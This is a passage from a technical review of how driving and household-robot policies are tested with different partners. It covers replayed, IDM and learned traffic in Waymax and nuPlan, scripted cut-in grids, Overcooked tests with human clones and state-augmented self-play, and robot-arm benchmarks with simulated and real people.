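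| Trained with | Tested with IDM cars | Tested with log replay |
|---|---|---|
| IDM cars | 6.50 ± 0.31 | 25.15 ± 0.76 |
| Log replay | 4.91 ± 0.70 | 8.67 ± 0.97 |

The policy trained with IDM cars collided 3.9 times as often with replayed cars as with IDM cars. (The paper's text gives this as "over 4x", slightly more than its table supports.) Fu and colleagues believe that the policy exploited the IDM cars, which stop to avoid hitting the robot and so give it less incentive to learn to avoid collisions itself. Nearly all of the decline was in how the policy dealt with other vehicles. Its steering seems to have held up, since it left the road in 3.74% of episodes with IDM cars and 4.91% with replayed ones.

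Some of the increase comes from the test itself, because replayed cars can't brake for anybody. The policy trained on log replay also did worse with them, by 3.8 percentage points, while the IDM-trained policy did worse by 18.7 points. If log replay adds the same difficulty for both, the remaining 15 points or so come from the difference in training. The IDM-trained policy learned too little about avoiding collisions, and the other policy had practiced with exactly the kind of car used in the test. This table doesn't show how much each of these contributed, but a third row, for a policy trained with neither kind of car, would help.

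In the left-hand column, the policy trained on log replay had fewer collisions in IDM traffic than the policy trained in that traffic. This is odd because the best response to IDM cars can't, by definition, do worse with them than another policy does, at least on the reward used in training. So IDM training probably didn't produce a policy close to the best response, which fits the explanation that forgiving traffic gives a learner few mistakes to learn from. With only three runs per row, luck may also have played a part.

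The rates are out of date. Fu and colleagues chose simple designs and expected later work to improve on them considerably. A policy can do well with IDM cars without having trained with them. The better of the two self-play policies that Sisask and colleagues trained collided in 2.20% of episodes in Waymax's IDM traffic. They list 0.43% for Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system with a network about ten times larger.

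### Deciding whose collision it was

Waymax's collision count ignores who was at fault. This matters most in log replay, where the other cars repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the robot. If the recorded driver waited at a junction and the robot drives on, the crossing traffic will go straight through it. The DQN policies strayed far from the recorded drives. In IDM traffic, they were on average about 10 metres from the recorded car's position at the same moment and typically travelled well over one and a half times as far along the route.

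Rerunning the last few seconds with the replayed car under IDM control can help sort these collisions. If that car avoids the robot with gentle braking, an ordinary driver probably would have too, and the collision is weak evidence about the policy. If it has to brake at 8 m/s², the robot forced its way in and avoided a crash in the rerun only because the other car reacted instantly.

The same measurement is useful even when there are no collisions. A policy may avoid collisions among IDM cars because those cars brake for it, so the designer should record how hard the robot makes them brake. This can differ a lot between two policies with equal collision rates.

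### Replayed, IDM and learned traffic in nuPlan

The nuPlan benchmark scores each planner, the program that decides where the robot car drives, from 0 to 100. The score combines progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, and falls to zero for a scenario with a serious failure such as a collision. In each 15-second scenario, the surrounding cars follow either their recorded paths or the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

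A recorded human drive shows how much the traffic model alone can change a score. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same recording scored 93.5 in replayed traffic and 80.3 among IDM cars. The collision-avoidance score fell from 98.8 to 85.6, while route completion stayed at 99.0. The score fell because IDM cars are no longer where the original cars were during the recording, and the replayed driver can't brake for them.

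IDM cars prevented many collisions in Waymax, but they cause collisions here because they react only to the vehicle ahead and ignore a robot approaching from the side. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows this at a junction, where an IDM car keeps to the centre of its lane and forces its way through while the robot is turning.

Several planners that learned by imitating recorded drivers also score lower when IDM controls the other cars. Jaeger and colleagues found that PlanTF fell from 84.6 to 76.1 and Diffusion Planner from 89.6 to 82.7. They attribute the drops to the difference between the replayed traffic used in training and the reactive traffic used in the test. Both planners mainly completed less of their routes. PlanTF's route completion score fell from 90.7 to 77.2, while its collision score improved slightly, from 94.2 to 95.2. Diffusion Planner's scores fell on both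 measures, but more on route completion.

A small drop in score between replayed and IDM traffic doesn't prove that a policy is robust if it was trained in both. The driving policy in *DriveZero* drops only from 95.2 to 94.3 on the same scenarios, but half of its training worlds had replayed traffic and half had IDM traffic. Its 14-point lead over the recorded human in IDM traffic is also misleading, because the recording can't react to the other cars. Its 1.6-point lead in replayed traffic is the fairer comparison.

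In November 2025, Peng and colleagues replaced the IDM cars with learned ones. These are controlled by a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into plausible movements. The model updates the movements ten times a second, so the cars can respond to the robot, change lanes and cut in. It controls only the vehicles most likely to interact with the robot, chosen by their distance, relative speed and direction. The others repeat their recorded movements. On a measure of how varied the traffic is, recorded traffic scores 0.988, the learned cars 0.987 and IDM cars 0.841.

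Eight planners drove in both versions. On a random selection of scenarios, several scores changed by five points or more, but the planners' ranking stayed the same. On Test14-hard, a selection of hard scenarios, the leaders changed. The table shows some of these results. The IDM and learned-car scores come from Peng and colleagues, and the log-replay scores come from a comparison in *DriveZero*.

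| Planner on Test14-hard | Log replay | IDM cars | Learned cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 76.0 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 69.7 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | not listed | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 65.1 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM used as a planner | 56.2 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Recorded human | 86.0 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

In traffic driven by IDM, PDM-Hybrid ranked first and PDM-Closed second. In traffic driven by a learned model, Diffusion Planner rose from third to first and PlanTF from fifth to second. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had been exploiting the simple IDM traffic and that learned planners are better at interacting. PDM-Closed extends IDM, so it plausibly benefits from traffic driven by the same formula. But RasterModel, also a learned planner, scored lower in the learned traffic on both selections.

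Much of the reordering may come from removing IDM, and less from adding cars that interact realistically. Every planner that has a log-replay score comes within four points of it with learned cars, and the planners rank in the same order. The recorded human also returns to almost exactly its log-replay score. The two sources' IDM scores for the same planner differ by up to 1.3 points, so small differences across the table mean little.

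Diffusion Planner and the learned test cars both use diffusion models built on the same type of network, so they might make similar mistakes. This can't fully explain the gains, because PlanTF isn't a diffusion model and gained more than Diffusion Planner.

PDM-Closed scored lower than PlanTF on the hard scenarios, but it avoided a score of zero about as often. When learned models drove the other cars, PDM-Closed scored above zero in 80.9% of these scenarios and PlanTF in 79.4%. But PDM-Closed scored above half on every main part of the test in only 46.7%, compared with 67.3% for PlanTF. A designer who cares mainly about crashes might not rank the two as the benchmark does.

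The choice of test traffic can also hide a benefit of training. *DriveZero*, from the carmaker Xiaomi, attributes the lack of improvement from self-play to the benchmark, whose IDM cars don't reward more natural interaction. Xiaomi used self-play for the policy it put in real cars. The explanation is reasonable, but confirming it would require a test with more responsive drivers.

### Looking at individual failures

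When collision rates change, a designer can find out why by watching the failures. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 56 failures in IDM traffic of the self-play policies they published in August 2026. In about a third, the car hit the edge of the road, and in 13% it passed another vehicle without leaving enough room. In another 20%, the simulator placed a vehicle in front of the policy's car or even inside it. No amount of training will prevent a collision with a vehicle placed inside the car, so a designer should remove those cases before comparing policies. About a quarter of the failures came from relying on other drivers to cooperate, as described in the previous section.

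Their tests in CARLA needed the same care. Their Transformer policy had 15 collisions with other vehicles:

- Five were side-swipes.
- Three happened in the oncoming lane while the policy was overtaking.
- Two happened because it didn't yield at a four-way stop.
- In three, another car hit it from behind.
- In one, another car drove into oncoming traffic.
- In one, the two vehicles were already touching when the route began.

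The last two were clearly not the policy's doing, and the three rear-end collisions may not have been either.

The red-light count was even less informative. The team watched 110 violations and estimated that 84% occurred because CARLA and their own simulator define the offence differently. In the other 16%, the policy drove round the stop line through the oncoming lane, which it had learned to do because its training simulator drew the line only across the lane entering the junction. A designer looking only at the total could easily miss this dangerous behaviour, since most of the violations came from the difference in definitions.

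### A test for sudden lane changes

None of the traffic described so far reliably produces a car that suddenly moves in front of the robot on a highway. IDM cars stay in their lanes, and recordings contain few very close lane changes. Peng and colleagues show learned cars cutting in, but do not measure how often or how closely they do it. Cars that imitate ordinary traffic well should make close cut-ins about as rarely as real drivers do, so a designer who wants to test the robot against close cut-ins has to script them.

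Waymax lets the engineer assign any vehicle in a scene to a separate model, so one scripted car can make the lane change while the rest of the traffic behaves as before. The script has to specify a gap, a speed difference and a sideways speed, and the test should vary all three.

A test can start with the gap and the speed difference between the robot and the other car. If the other car appears in the lane without warning and then holds its speed, a robot that starts braking after 0.5 seconds and slows at 4 m/s², as in the previous section, needs 5.6 metres when it is 5 m/s faster. At a difference of 10 m/s it needs 17.5 metres, about three times as much, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed difference.

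These distances can serve as a reference for judging a policy. A collision counts as avoidable if the reference robot would have stopped closing the gap in time, and unavoidable if it would also have hit the other car. The next table applies this rule to the slow robot from the previous section, which waits 1.5 seconds before braking and so needs 10.6 and 27.5 metres.

| Gap | Robot 5 m/s faster | Robot 10 m/s faster |
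|---|---|---|
| 4 m | unavoidable collision | unavoidable collision |
| 8 m | avoidable collision | unavoidable collision |
| 12 m | no collision | unavoidable collision |
| 20 m | no collision | avoidable collision |
| 30 m | no collision | no collision |

The slow robot collides in six of the ten cases, but the reference robot would also have collided in four of those, so a fairer figure is two collisions in the six avoidable cases. The table also shows that the two robots get identical results at 4-metre and 30-metre gaps, so a test using only those gaps would not distinguish them. Most test cases should use gaps close to the distance at which the reference robot just avoids contact, because a difference in reaction time decides the outcome there.

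Unavoidable collisions are still worth recording because their severity can differ. At a speed difference of 10 m/s and a gap of 12 metres, the reference robot hits the other car at 6.6 m/s. The slow robot reaches the car before starting to brake, so it hits at 10 m/s.

Whether a collision is unavoidable also depends on what the reference robot is allowed to do. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it needs 11.3 metres at a speed difference of 10 m/s, so the 12-metre case becomes avoidable. The policies that Sisask and colleagues trained can't brake harder than 4 m/s², so they would fail that case because of a limit their designers set. A reference robot that can also swerve into an empty lane would avoid more collisions. The designer should therefore state the limits next to the results.

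The faster the other car moves sideways, the less warning the robot gets. With lanes 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.9 metres wide, a car in the middle of the next lane has to move 1.6 metres sideways before it is in the robot's way, which takes 0.8 seconds at 2 m/s and 3.2 seconds at 0.5 m/s. The table gives the gap, in metres, that the robot needs when the other car gets in its way, assuming the robot starts braking 0.5 seconds after the sideways movement begins.

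| Sideways speed | Robot 5 m/s faster | Robot 10 m/s faster |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 5.6 | 17.5 |
| 2 m/s | 1.8 | 9.7 |
| 1 m/s | less than 0.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0 | 0 |

A robot that ignores sideways movement gets none of this benefit and needs the distances in the top row every time. A policy trained among cars that stay in their lanes may do this, because sideways movement never led to a lane change in its training. If its results don't improve as the lane change gets slower, it probably isn't using the warning. But a slow lane change is also harder to recognise early. After half a second at 0.5 m/s, the other car has moved only 25 centimetres, which could just be someone driving a little off-centre. The designer should include cars that drift this far and return, to check that the policy doesn't brake for all of them.

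The script also has to specify what the other driver does next. If she speeds up, the test is easier for the robot than in the tables. If she brakes, it may be much harder. For example, if the reference robot is travelling at 30 m/s and a car at 25 m/s appears without warning and immediately brakes to a stop at 4 m/s², the robot needs a gap of about 49 metres, compared with 5.6 metres if the other driver holds her speed. A fair test includes all three reactions, with the results for each reported separately.

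With five gaps, four speed differences, three sideways speeds and three reactions, the grid has 180 combinations. Running each 20 times with slightly different starting positions takes 3,600 episodes, which is a modest number for a fast simulator. Fu and colleagues could run 44,000 scenarios in less than two minutes on a machine with eight graphics cards, though a large policy would take longer.

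One weakness of the grid is that the designer sets the gap by hand, so the results don't show whether a policy keeps its distance from cars that might cut in. To test this, the designer can add episodes that begin 10 seconds earlier and let the policy choose its own position before the scripted car moves. A policy with average reactions may do well in these episodes because it rarely drives where a cut-in would be dangerous.

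### What each kind of simulated driver can reveal

Each kind of traffic reveals only some of a policy's faults, so the policy should be tested in several kinds, each with its own column in the training-by-test table.

| Other cars | What they can reveal | What they can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| IDM cars | Trouble with queues and with cars that ignore the robot at junctions; how hard the robot makes others brake | Its reaction to a car that changes lanes unexpectedly; how it copes when the car behind doesn't brake |
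| Log replay | Dependence on other drivers giving way; reactions to real lane changes | Whether a real driver would have avoided the collision; how the robot and another driver settle who goes first |
| Learned cars | Trouble with ordinary merging, yielding and lane changes | Reactions to behaviour that is rare in the recordings; mistakes that the policy and the cars have in common |
| Copies of the policy | Whether training worked | Trouble with drivers who have different habits |
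| Scripted lane changes | The smallest gap the policy can handle, and whether it uses early warning signs | How often such lane changes happen; surprises that nobody scripted |

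## Testing a kitchen robot with partners it was not trained with

A designer can test a kitchen robot, like a driving one, by keeping its policy fixed and changing its partner. But the players in Overcooked share one score, which is harder to interpret than a collision rate. A slow partner lowers the score whatever the robot does, and a busy one can raise it even when the robot does very little.

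### One clone for training and another for testing

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested robots on the five Overcooked layouts, first with a held-out clone and then with people. From their recorded games, each about 1,200 steps long, they discarded pairs who scored less than roughly what one person could score alone. This left 12 to 17 games per layout, with the fewest in Forced Coordination and the most in Asymmetric Advantages. They fitted five training clones to half of the games and five test clones to the other half, then picked one of each by hand. They made sure the test clone scored slightly higher than the training clone, because a real person would probably play better than an imitation.

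They compared robots from three training methods:

- Self-play.
- Population-based training, in which three policies train with one another and an altered copy of the best policy regularly replaces the worst.
- Training with the cloned human.

A robot that trained only with a competent clone often learned to do little and let the clone earn the reward. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play on four of the layouts and gradually introduced the clone. They didn't need to do this in Forced Coordination, because neither player can earn any reward alone in that layout.

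Each robot played 400-step games with the test clone. The robots from self-play and population training scored very well with partners trained the same way, but far lower with the test clone. They struggled to match even a robot that only imitated people. The clone-trained robot did better than the self-play and population-trained robots.

Part of the drop comes from the partner, since the test clone plays less efficiently than a trained policy. To measure this, Carroll and colleagues trained another robot directly with the test clone. Its score estimates the best score possible with that partner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a self-play robot earns 200 points with its copy and 100 with the test clone, and that the robot trained with the test clone earns 160. Then 40 of the lost points come from the partner's limits and 60 from the self-play robot's failure to work with the clone.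 In the experiment, the robot trained with the training clone came closer to the estimated best score than the self-play robots did, but fell short because the two clones behave differently.

### The same robots with people

The result was similar but weaker in the user study, which had 60 participants. The table shows how the clone-trained robot compared with the other two, and how good Carroll and colleagues thought the clone was.

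| Layout | Clone-trained robot with people | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Better than both other robots and than pairs of people | Good |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Better than both, and than pairs of people, from one starting position; left most of the work to its partner from the other | Good |
| Coordination Ring | Better than both other robots and than pairs of people | Good |
| Forced Coordination | About level with the better of the other two | Poor |
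| Counter Circuit | About level with the better of the other two | Poor |

In Coordination Ring, the clone-trained robot could both lead and follow. It kept to the shorter route when carrying a plate to the pot, even if a person was in the way, but when carrying onions it usually took whichever route the person left free.

The clone-trained robot's advantage was probably smaller with people because its training clone was more like the test clone than like a person, and because people learned to work around the self-play robots' fixed habits. The clone-trained robot gained less from this learning because it had fewer habits that got in people's way. It also couldn't learn to make use of a partner who adapts, because its clone never adapted.

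After Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, the clone-trained robot scored significantly higher over all layouts than the self-play robot (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01). Some of the removed games were broken, and in many others the participant mostly watched the robot or got in its way. The researchers suspect that these participants, who knew they were playing with a machine, wanted to see what would break it. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), while the advantage over population training remained.

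Removing these games makes sense for measuring cooperation, but they may be the most informative games in the study about how a robot copes with unexpected people. A designer should report them separately, because a child in a real kitchen may well stand in front of a robot to see what it does.

### How much a held-out clone can reveal

The test clone was new to the robot but represented only a small part of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares, on three layouts, games between clones with the human games from the 2019 study, measuring each player's share of the soups delivered and of the onions put in pots. The clones reproduced only some of the ways people divided the work. A robot can therefore pass a test with a held-out clone without meeting, for example, a partner who leaves all the serving to it.

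The same two shares would also reveal a robot that lets its partner do the work. A designer can record them with no extra effort, and they would distinguish a good team score in which the robot delivered 5% of the soups from one in which it delivered half.

Clones also make results hard to compare between papers. One robot may score 140 and another 120 only because the first had a better clone as its partner. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) points out that researchers fit clones to small sets of human games, and its authors published their own clones so that others could repeat the test.

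### Planning with the wrong human model

Carroll and colleagues also gave a human model to a planner like the one described earlier. The planner did well when the model was an exact copy of the test clone, but with the training clone it could do much worse than the original planner, which had no human model.

The robot and its partner got stuck because the researchers made the training clone and the test clone always take their single most probable action. Searching through random choices would have taken too long. Suppose the robot is waiting for its partner to step away from a pot. The training clone would step away, but the test clone's most probable action is to stand still. Nothing changes, so both players make the same choices again at the next step. These loops lasted until the end of the game and left the pair with few points or none.

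A little randomness would shorten these loops. If the test clone stepped aside with a probability of 10% at each step, the robot would wait ten steps on average. A real person would also lose patience, so the test probably exaggerates the problem. Designers can still measure the longest stretch of a game in which neither the players nor the objects change position. The planning experiment covered only two layouts, so it doesn't show how common such loops are.

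### Missing situations or missing coordination?

The 2019 results have two competing explanations. Self-play robots may fail because they don't understand how people coordinate, or because a new partner takes them into states they never visited in training. The two explanations call for different remedies, since a designer can train a robot in a wider range of states without any data about people.

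Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation was unlikely. Population training should produce robots that cope with more states, but their population-trained robots had the same trouble. Their planner can work out a move from any state, and it also did much worse with the test clone than with itself. But they acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the loss.

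Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that it does, and illustrate the idea with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several numbered buttons. If she presses button $a$, bulb $2a$ lights up for a cat and bulb $2a+1$ for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and has to name the animal. He can always succeed, because an even-numbered bulb means a cat and an odd-numbered one means a dog, whichever button Alice presses.

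In self-play, though, Alice settles on one button. If it is button 3, Bob sees only bulbs 6 and 7. A new Alice who presses button 5 lights bulb 10 or 11, and Bob's answer may be wrong. The two players don't need to agree on a code to avoid this. When Gessler and colleagues trained Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he scored perfectly with every partner.

They then applied the same reasoning to the five kitchens. Their method, state-augmented self-play, trains ten policies in ten rounds:

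1. Every policy plays some games with every other policy.
2. The program saves every tenth state from these games.
3. Each policy trains with copies of itself as usual, but every episode starts from a randomly chosen saved state.

The policies never train with each other, so they can't develop shared conventions that way. They only practise continuing from the situations that mixed pairs get into. The total amount of training is the same as in ordinary self-play.

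The table gives average scores with a copy and with policies from the other training runs.

| Layout | Ordinary: copy | Ordinary: other runs | Augmented: copy | Augmented: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

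On the last three layouts, some ordinary pairs failed almost completely, but no augmented pair did. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage causes most of the failures, and that the original game is therefore a poor test of coordination with unfamiliar partners.

The improvement is large, but whether it closes "most" of the gap depends on the layout and the measure. The gap between scores with copies and scores with partners from other runs shrank by 87% in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. The last figure is low partly because some augmented policies found a faster way to play with their copies. By another measure, augmented policies paired with partners from other runs score 93% as much as ordinary policies do with their own copies in Coordination Ring, and 86% as much in Counter Circuit.

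The test was also easier than it looks, because the saved states came from games among the same ten policies that later served as test partners. A policy had never trained with those partners, but it had practised in situations that earlier versions of them caused. Testing with an eleventh policy that was kept out of the whole process would avoid this overlap.

A bigger limitation is that all of the partners were trained policies. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play policies from different runs cooperated almost perfectly, but Carroll and colleagues found that self-play robots did worse with people than the clone-trained robot in the same layouts. Few strategies earn a high score there, so separate training runs probably arrive at similar habits, which people don't share. When Gessler and colleagues played with the robots from the 2019 study themselves, a few plates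 left on the counters in Cramped Room were enough to stop the robots from making progress, including the one trained with a clone. Some stood in a corner, while others kept putting an onion down and picking it up again.

The failure with the plates supports the coverage explanation, since the robot had every skill it needed and only the scene was unfamiliar. The planner's failure supports the prediction explanation, since it had no unfamiliar states but predicted that its partner would move faster than she did. Both causes can operate in the same game, and wider coverage mainly shortens the recovery. In the scene with the onion and the plate, a robot with good state coverage would act correctly once both players held a plate, but it would still have walked to the plates because nothing in its training had corrected its prediction about its partner.

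An experiment with people could separate the effect of training with a human clone from the effect of augmenting the starting states. It would need four robots trained on the same layouts: one with both methods, one with neither, and one with each method alone. If the robot trained with only augmented starting states did as well as the clone-trained robots, designers could avoid recording people.

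### Tasks where coverage is not enough

Gessler and colleagues also built a new version of the game in which the players have to share information. Each player sees only the nearby squares. The kitchen has several ingredients, the recipe changes at random, and a sign showing the current recipe may be visible to only one player. Players can lose 20 points for a wrong soup.

In the "grounded coordination" tasks, the player who can see the sign can press a button that shows the recipe to the other player, for a small penalty. The "test-time protocol" tasks have no button, but both players learn whether a soup was correct, so they could work out a code as they play. In the "demo cook" tasks, a player can show the recipe only by starting to cook it. These are the scores in the simpler version of each.

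| Task | Ordinary: copy | Ordinary: other runs | Augmented: copy | Augmented: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Test-time protocol | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Demo cook | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |

Many of these pairs scored below 0, which is what a pair would score by standing still for the whole game. When a policy plays with its copy, it avoids the penalty for pressing the button by inventing a signal that has no penalty, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter. A partner from another training run may have seen that ingredient there many times, but in its own training the signal meant a different recipe or nothing. More practice in the same state can't teach it which recipe this particular partner is signaling.

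Demo cook is the exception. The guessing game suggests this is because an ingredient in the pot means the same thing whoever put it there, so a policy that has seen enough half-filled pots can learn to interpret them. In the larger versions of the three tasks, augmentation changed scores with partners from other training runs by at most 20 points. Gessler and colleagues also tried two methods designed for unfamiliar partners, but neither came close to the scores policies earn with copies of themselves.

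### Robot arms and simulated people

In Overcooked, a player who walks into somebody loses a step. A robot arm can injure her. Zhou, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *HARP-Bench*, test simulated arms at a table with an animated person whose movements come from recordings of people. The benchmark has 37 tasks, and an episode counts as a success only if the robot finishes without touching the person. The tasks cover four conditions:

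- Cueing: the person shows what she needs, for example by carrying a plate to a closed microwave.
- Contribution: she does part of the job herself.
- Interruption: she picks up an object just as the robot is about to grasp it, and later puts it back.
- Co-presence: she does something unrelated close by.

The table compares the success rates of two hand-written "expert" programs and two learned policies. Both programs have exact information about every object, but only one also has information about what the person is doing, so the difference between them shows how much success depends on understanding the person. Of the learned policies, ACT imitates demonstrations, and $\pi_0$ is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

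| Condition | Expert informed about the person | Expert not informed | $\pi_0$ | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing | 99% | 38% | 16% | 11% |
| Contribution | 99% | 54% | 16% | 4% |
| Interruption | 100% | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| Co-presence | 98% | 97% | 31% | 18% |

The uninformed expert does almost perfectly when the person is only nearby and fails completely when she takes the object it needs. The learned policies do badly everywhere, even though their training included 300 demonstrations of each task with the same kinds of human actions. Their low scores therefore reflect both trouble with people and ordinary trouble with grasping and placing things.

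Zhou and colleagues tested a version of ACT, trained without anyone present, both alone and with a person. It succeeded in 42% of episodes alone but averaged 10% when a person took part. Even when the person was only working nearby, it succeeded in just 14%. Part of the drop may be because the person changes what the cameras see, and part because any contact counts as a failure. Training on the same number of demonstrations, but with a person included, raised the average from 10% to 15%, with almost no loss when the robot worked alone.

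Across all tasks, $\pi_0$ succeeded about twice as often as ACT (19% against 10%), but it also hit the person about twice as often (21% against 10%). All four learned policies that Zhou and colleagues tested hit the person at least about as often as they finished the task. A robot that hardly moves will rarely hit anyone, so designers should compare collision rates between policies that get a similar amount done.

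In one of several kitchen tasks, a person who has been chopping vegetables offers the robot her knife, and the robot has to put it in a knife box. All four learned policies failed in every episode. But they also succeeded at most 2% of the time when she offered a small, harmless object, so the result mostly shows that they can't yet take things from people. Policies would need to be able to do that before the task could test whether they handle a blade safely.

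The animated person follows a script, so she doesn't step back if the arm comes too close or take over if it hesitates. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried one task, putting objects in a bin, with a real arm and a real person. After training without people, the arm succeeded in 40% of 30 trials when working alone, 13% when the person did part of the job and 0% when she picked up its object. Training on matching demonstrations from the simulator raised the 13% to 33% but left the 0% unchanged. The improvement is six more successes in 30 trials, which is encouraging but could be partly luck.

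### Robot arms and real people

In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 164 hours of a two-armed robot working with a person across 60 tasks. An operator controlled the arms remotely while another person sat or stood across the table. The team then trained policies on about 200 episodes for each of six test tasks and ran 20 trials per task. The gains over policies trained on recordings without a person were largest in sorting waste and packing boxes, where the robot and the person reach into the same area.

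They also changed the conditions and tested their better policy again without further training.

| Change | Tasks | Original success | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes in new colours | All six | 75.8% | 65.0% |
| New people with different builds | All six | 75.8% | 64.2% |
| New background | Waste sorting | 65% | 65% |
| New background | Food storage | 70% | 65% |
| Two people | Waste sorting | 65% | 65% |

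The robot succeeded about 13 fewer times in 120 trials when its partner wore unfamiliar clothes, and about 13 fewer when the partner was a new person, mostly because it dropped or missed objects. The exception was pointing, which the robot followed less reliably when the person had an unfamiliar build.

Most of these changes affect how the person looks, while her behaviour stays close to the recordings. In waste sorting, for example, the protocol fixes the order in which she picks up the rubbish. The tests show that the policy doesn't depend too heavily on a particular shirt colour or laboratory wall, but they provide much less evidence of how it reacts to a person who does something new.

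The test with two people comes closest. With one person, the policy had backed away in all 92 conflicts, or moments when the person's arm entered the robot's work area. A robot that collided in 3% of conflicts would still have about a 6% chance of matching that record. With two people standing side by side, the policy avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at once, which never occurs in the training data.

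Two collisions in 46 conflicts is about 4%, but that figure probably understates the problem. The two people were taking turns, so their movements overlapped only some of the time. If both were moving in, say, six of the 46 conflicts, the policy collided in a third of those. Song and colleagues don't report how many conflicts involved both people moving, and a designer who runs a similar test should count them separately. The success rate was 65% with either one person or two, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

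The robot's reaction also depends on what its operators did in the recordings. In an early version of waste sorting, they stopped the arms in place whenever the person came close, and the resulting policy often hit her. A stationary arm is still an obstacle, and someone looking at the next bottle may move her hand into it. After the team told the operators to pull the arms back, the policy learned to move out of the way.

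Waiting was just as sensitive. When the person in the training recordings always pointed straight after the instruction, the policy started moving before she had pointed. Song and colleagues then varied the delay from 0 to 30 seconds, and the new policy waited up to four minutes. But with nobody in the room, it still waited for a gesture, even though the written instruction already named the container. Adding recordings without a person fixed this. A test of unexpected behaviour should therefore include a partner who leaves as well as one who reaches in.

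### What the grid leaves out of a kitchen

Researchers can run thousands of games with dozens of partners in a grid kitchen, which makes it useful for finding bad predictions and bad habits. It can't show whether the robot is safe to stand next to. The table lists what the game and the robot studies cover.

| Part of a real kitchen | Overcooked | HARP-Bench | HABIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous motion | No; players move one square at a time | Simulated arm and animated person | Real arms and real people |
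| Heat | A timer on the pot | A skillet, a stove and a microwave, but no measure of heat | Not in the six test tasks |
| Blades | No | The person hands over a knife | The person packs a knife while the robot works beside her |
| Speech | No | Written instructions | Written instructions and pointing; no sound recorded |

Continuous motion is the only factor that both robot studies test properly. It changes how the robot should react, because an arm takes time to stop and the person can move into its path while it is stopping.

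HARP-Bench and HABIT mostly treat hot pans and knives like any other object. HARP-Bench scores where things end up and whether the robot touched the person, so a robot that swings a hot pan 15 centimetres from her face can still pass. Its separate measure of closeness uses a 10-centimetre threshold for every object. In a real kitchen, the safe distance depends on what the robot is holding, and contact with a knife matters much more than contact with a spoon. HABIT counts contact with anything the person is holding as a failure, including the knife in her hand, but the robot never picks up the knife in that task.

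Cooks also warn each other out loud. A cook carrying a boiling pot behind a colleague says so, and the colleague stays still. None of these tests includes such a warning, so a robot could do well in all of them and still bump into the person carrying the pot when it backs away from someone else's reaching hand.

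## Searching for the human behaviour that makes a policy fail

So far, every test partner has been a person, a recording or a model that the designer picked in advance. A robot may do well with all of them and still fail when someone does something that none of them did. Designers can search for such behaviour, most easily by writing odd situations by hand. They can also train a simulated person to make the robot fail, which takes more effort. For driving, other methods make dangerous moments more common in simulated traffic and then correct the measured crash rate to account for the increase.

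### Why random tests miss rare behaviour

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random episodes is $1-(1-p)^n$. If a sudden cut-in happens once in 10,000 episodes, 1,000 episodes give about a 10% chance of seeing one, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000. Those 30,000 episodes contain only about three cut-ins on average, which is too few to tell whether a policy handles them well or succeeded by luck.

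Failures become harder to find as the policy improves. If a cut-in occurs once in 10,000 episodes, a policy that crashes in one cut-in out of ten will crash about once in 100,000 episodes, while a better one that crashes in one out of a hundred will crash about once in a million. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) estimates that evaluating an automated car in ordinary traffic would take hundreds of millions of miles.

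Tests in ordinary traffic can miss many of a policy's failures. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, tested a policy that had learned by imitating recorded highway drivers. Its collision rate was 1.9% in ordinary highway scenes, where the policy drove every car, and 40.4% in more than 100 scenes that engineers had designed by hand, with aggressive cut-ins, hard braking and cars stopped on the shoulder. The 40.4% figure doesn't estimate how often the policy would crash on a real road, since the engineers chose the scenes for their difficulty.

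### Tests written by hand

Programmers check their code with unit tests, each a short test of a single case with a known right answer. Knott and colleagues wrote similar tests for Overcooked. Each starts from a chosen position with a chosen partner, and the robot passes if it does the right thing within a time limit.

| What is unusual | Situation | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| The state | A finished soup is standing on a counter | Pick it up and serve it |
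| The state | A plate or onion that the robot needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| The state | The robot is holding the wrong object | Put it down |
| The state | The robot starts in an unlikely place | Carry on |
| The state | An unlikely number of objects are on the counters | Carry on |
| The partner | She blocks the dispenser the robot needs | Take the object from a counter |
| The partner | She holds the same object and is closer to using it | Put its own down |
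| The partner | The robot is in her way | Move |
| The partner, as seen over time | She stands still | Take over her jobs |
| The partner, as seen over time | She moves at random | Take over her jobs |

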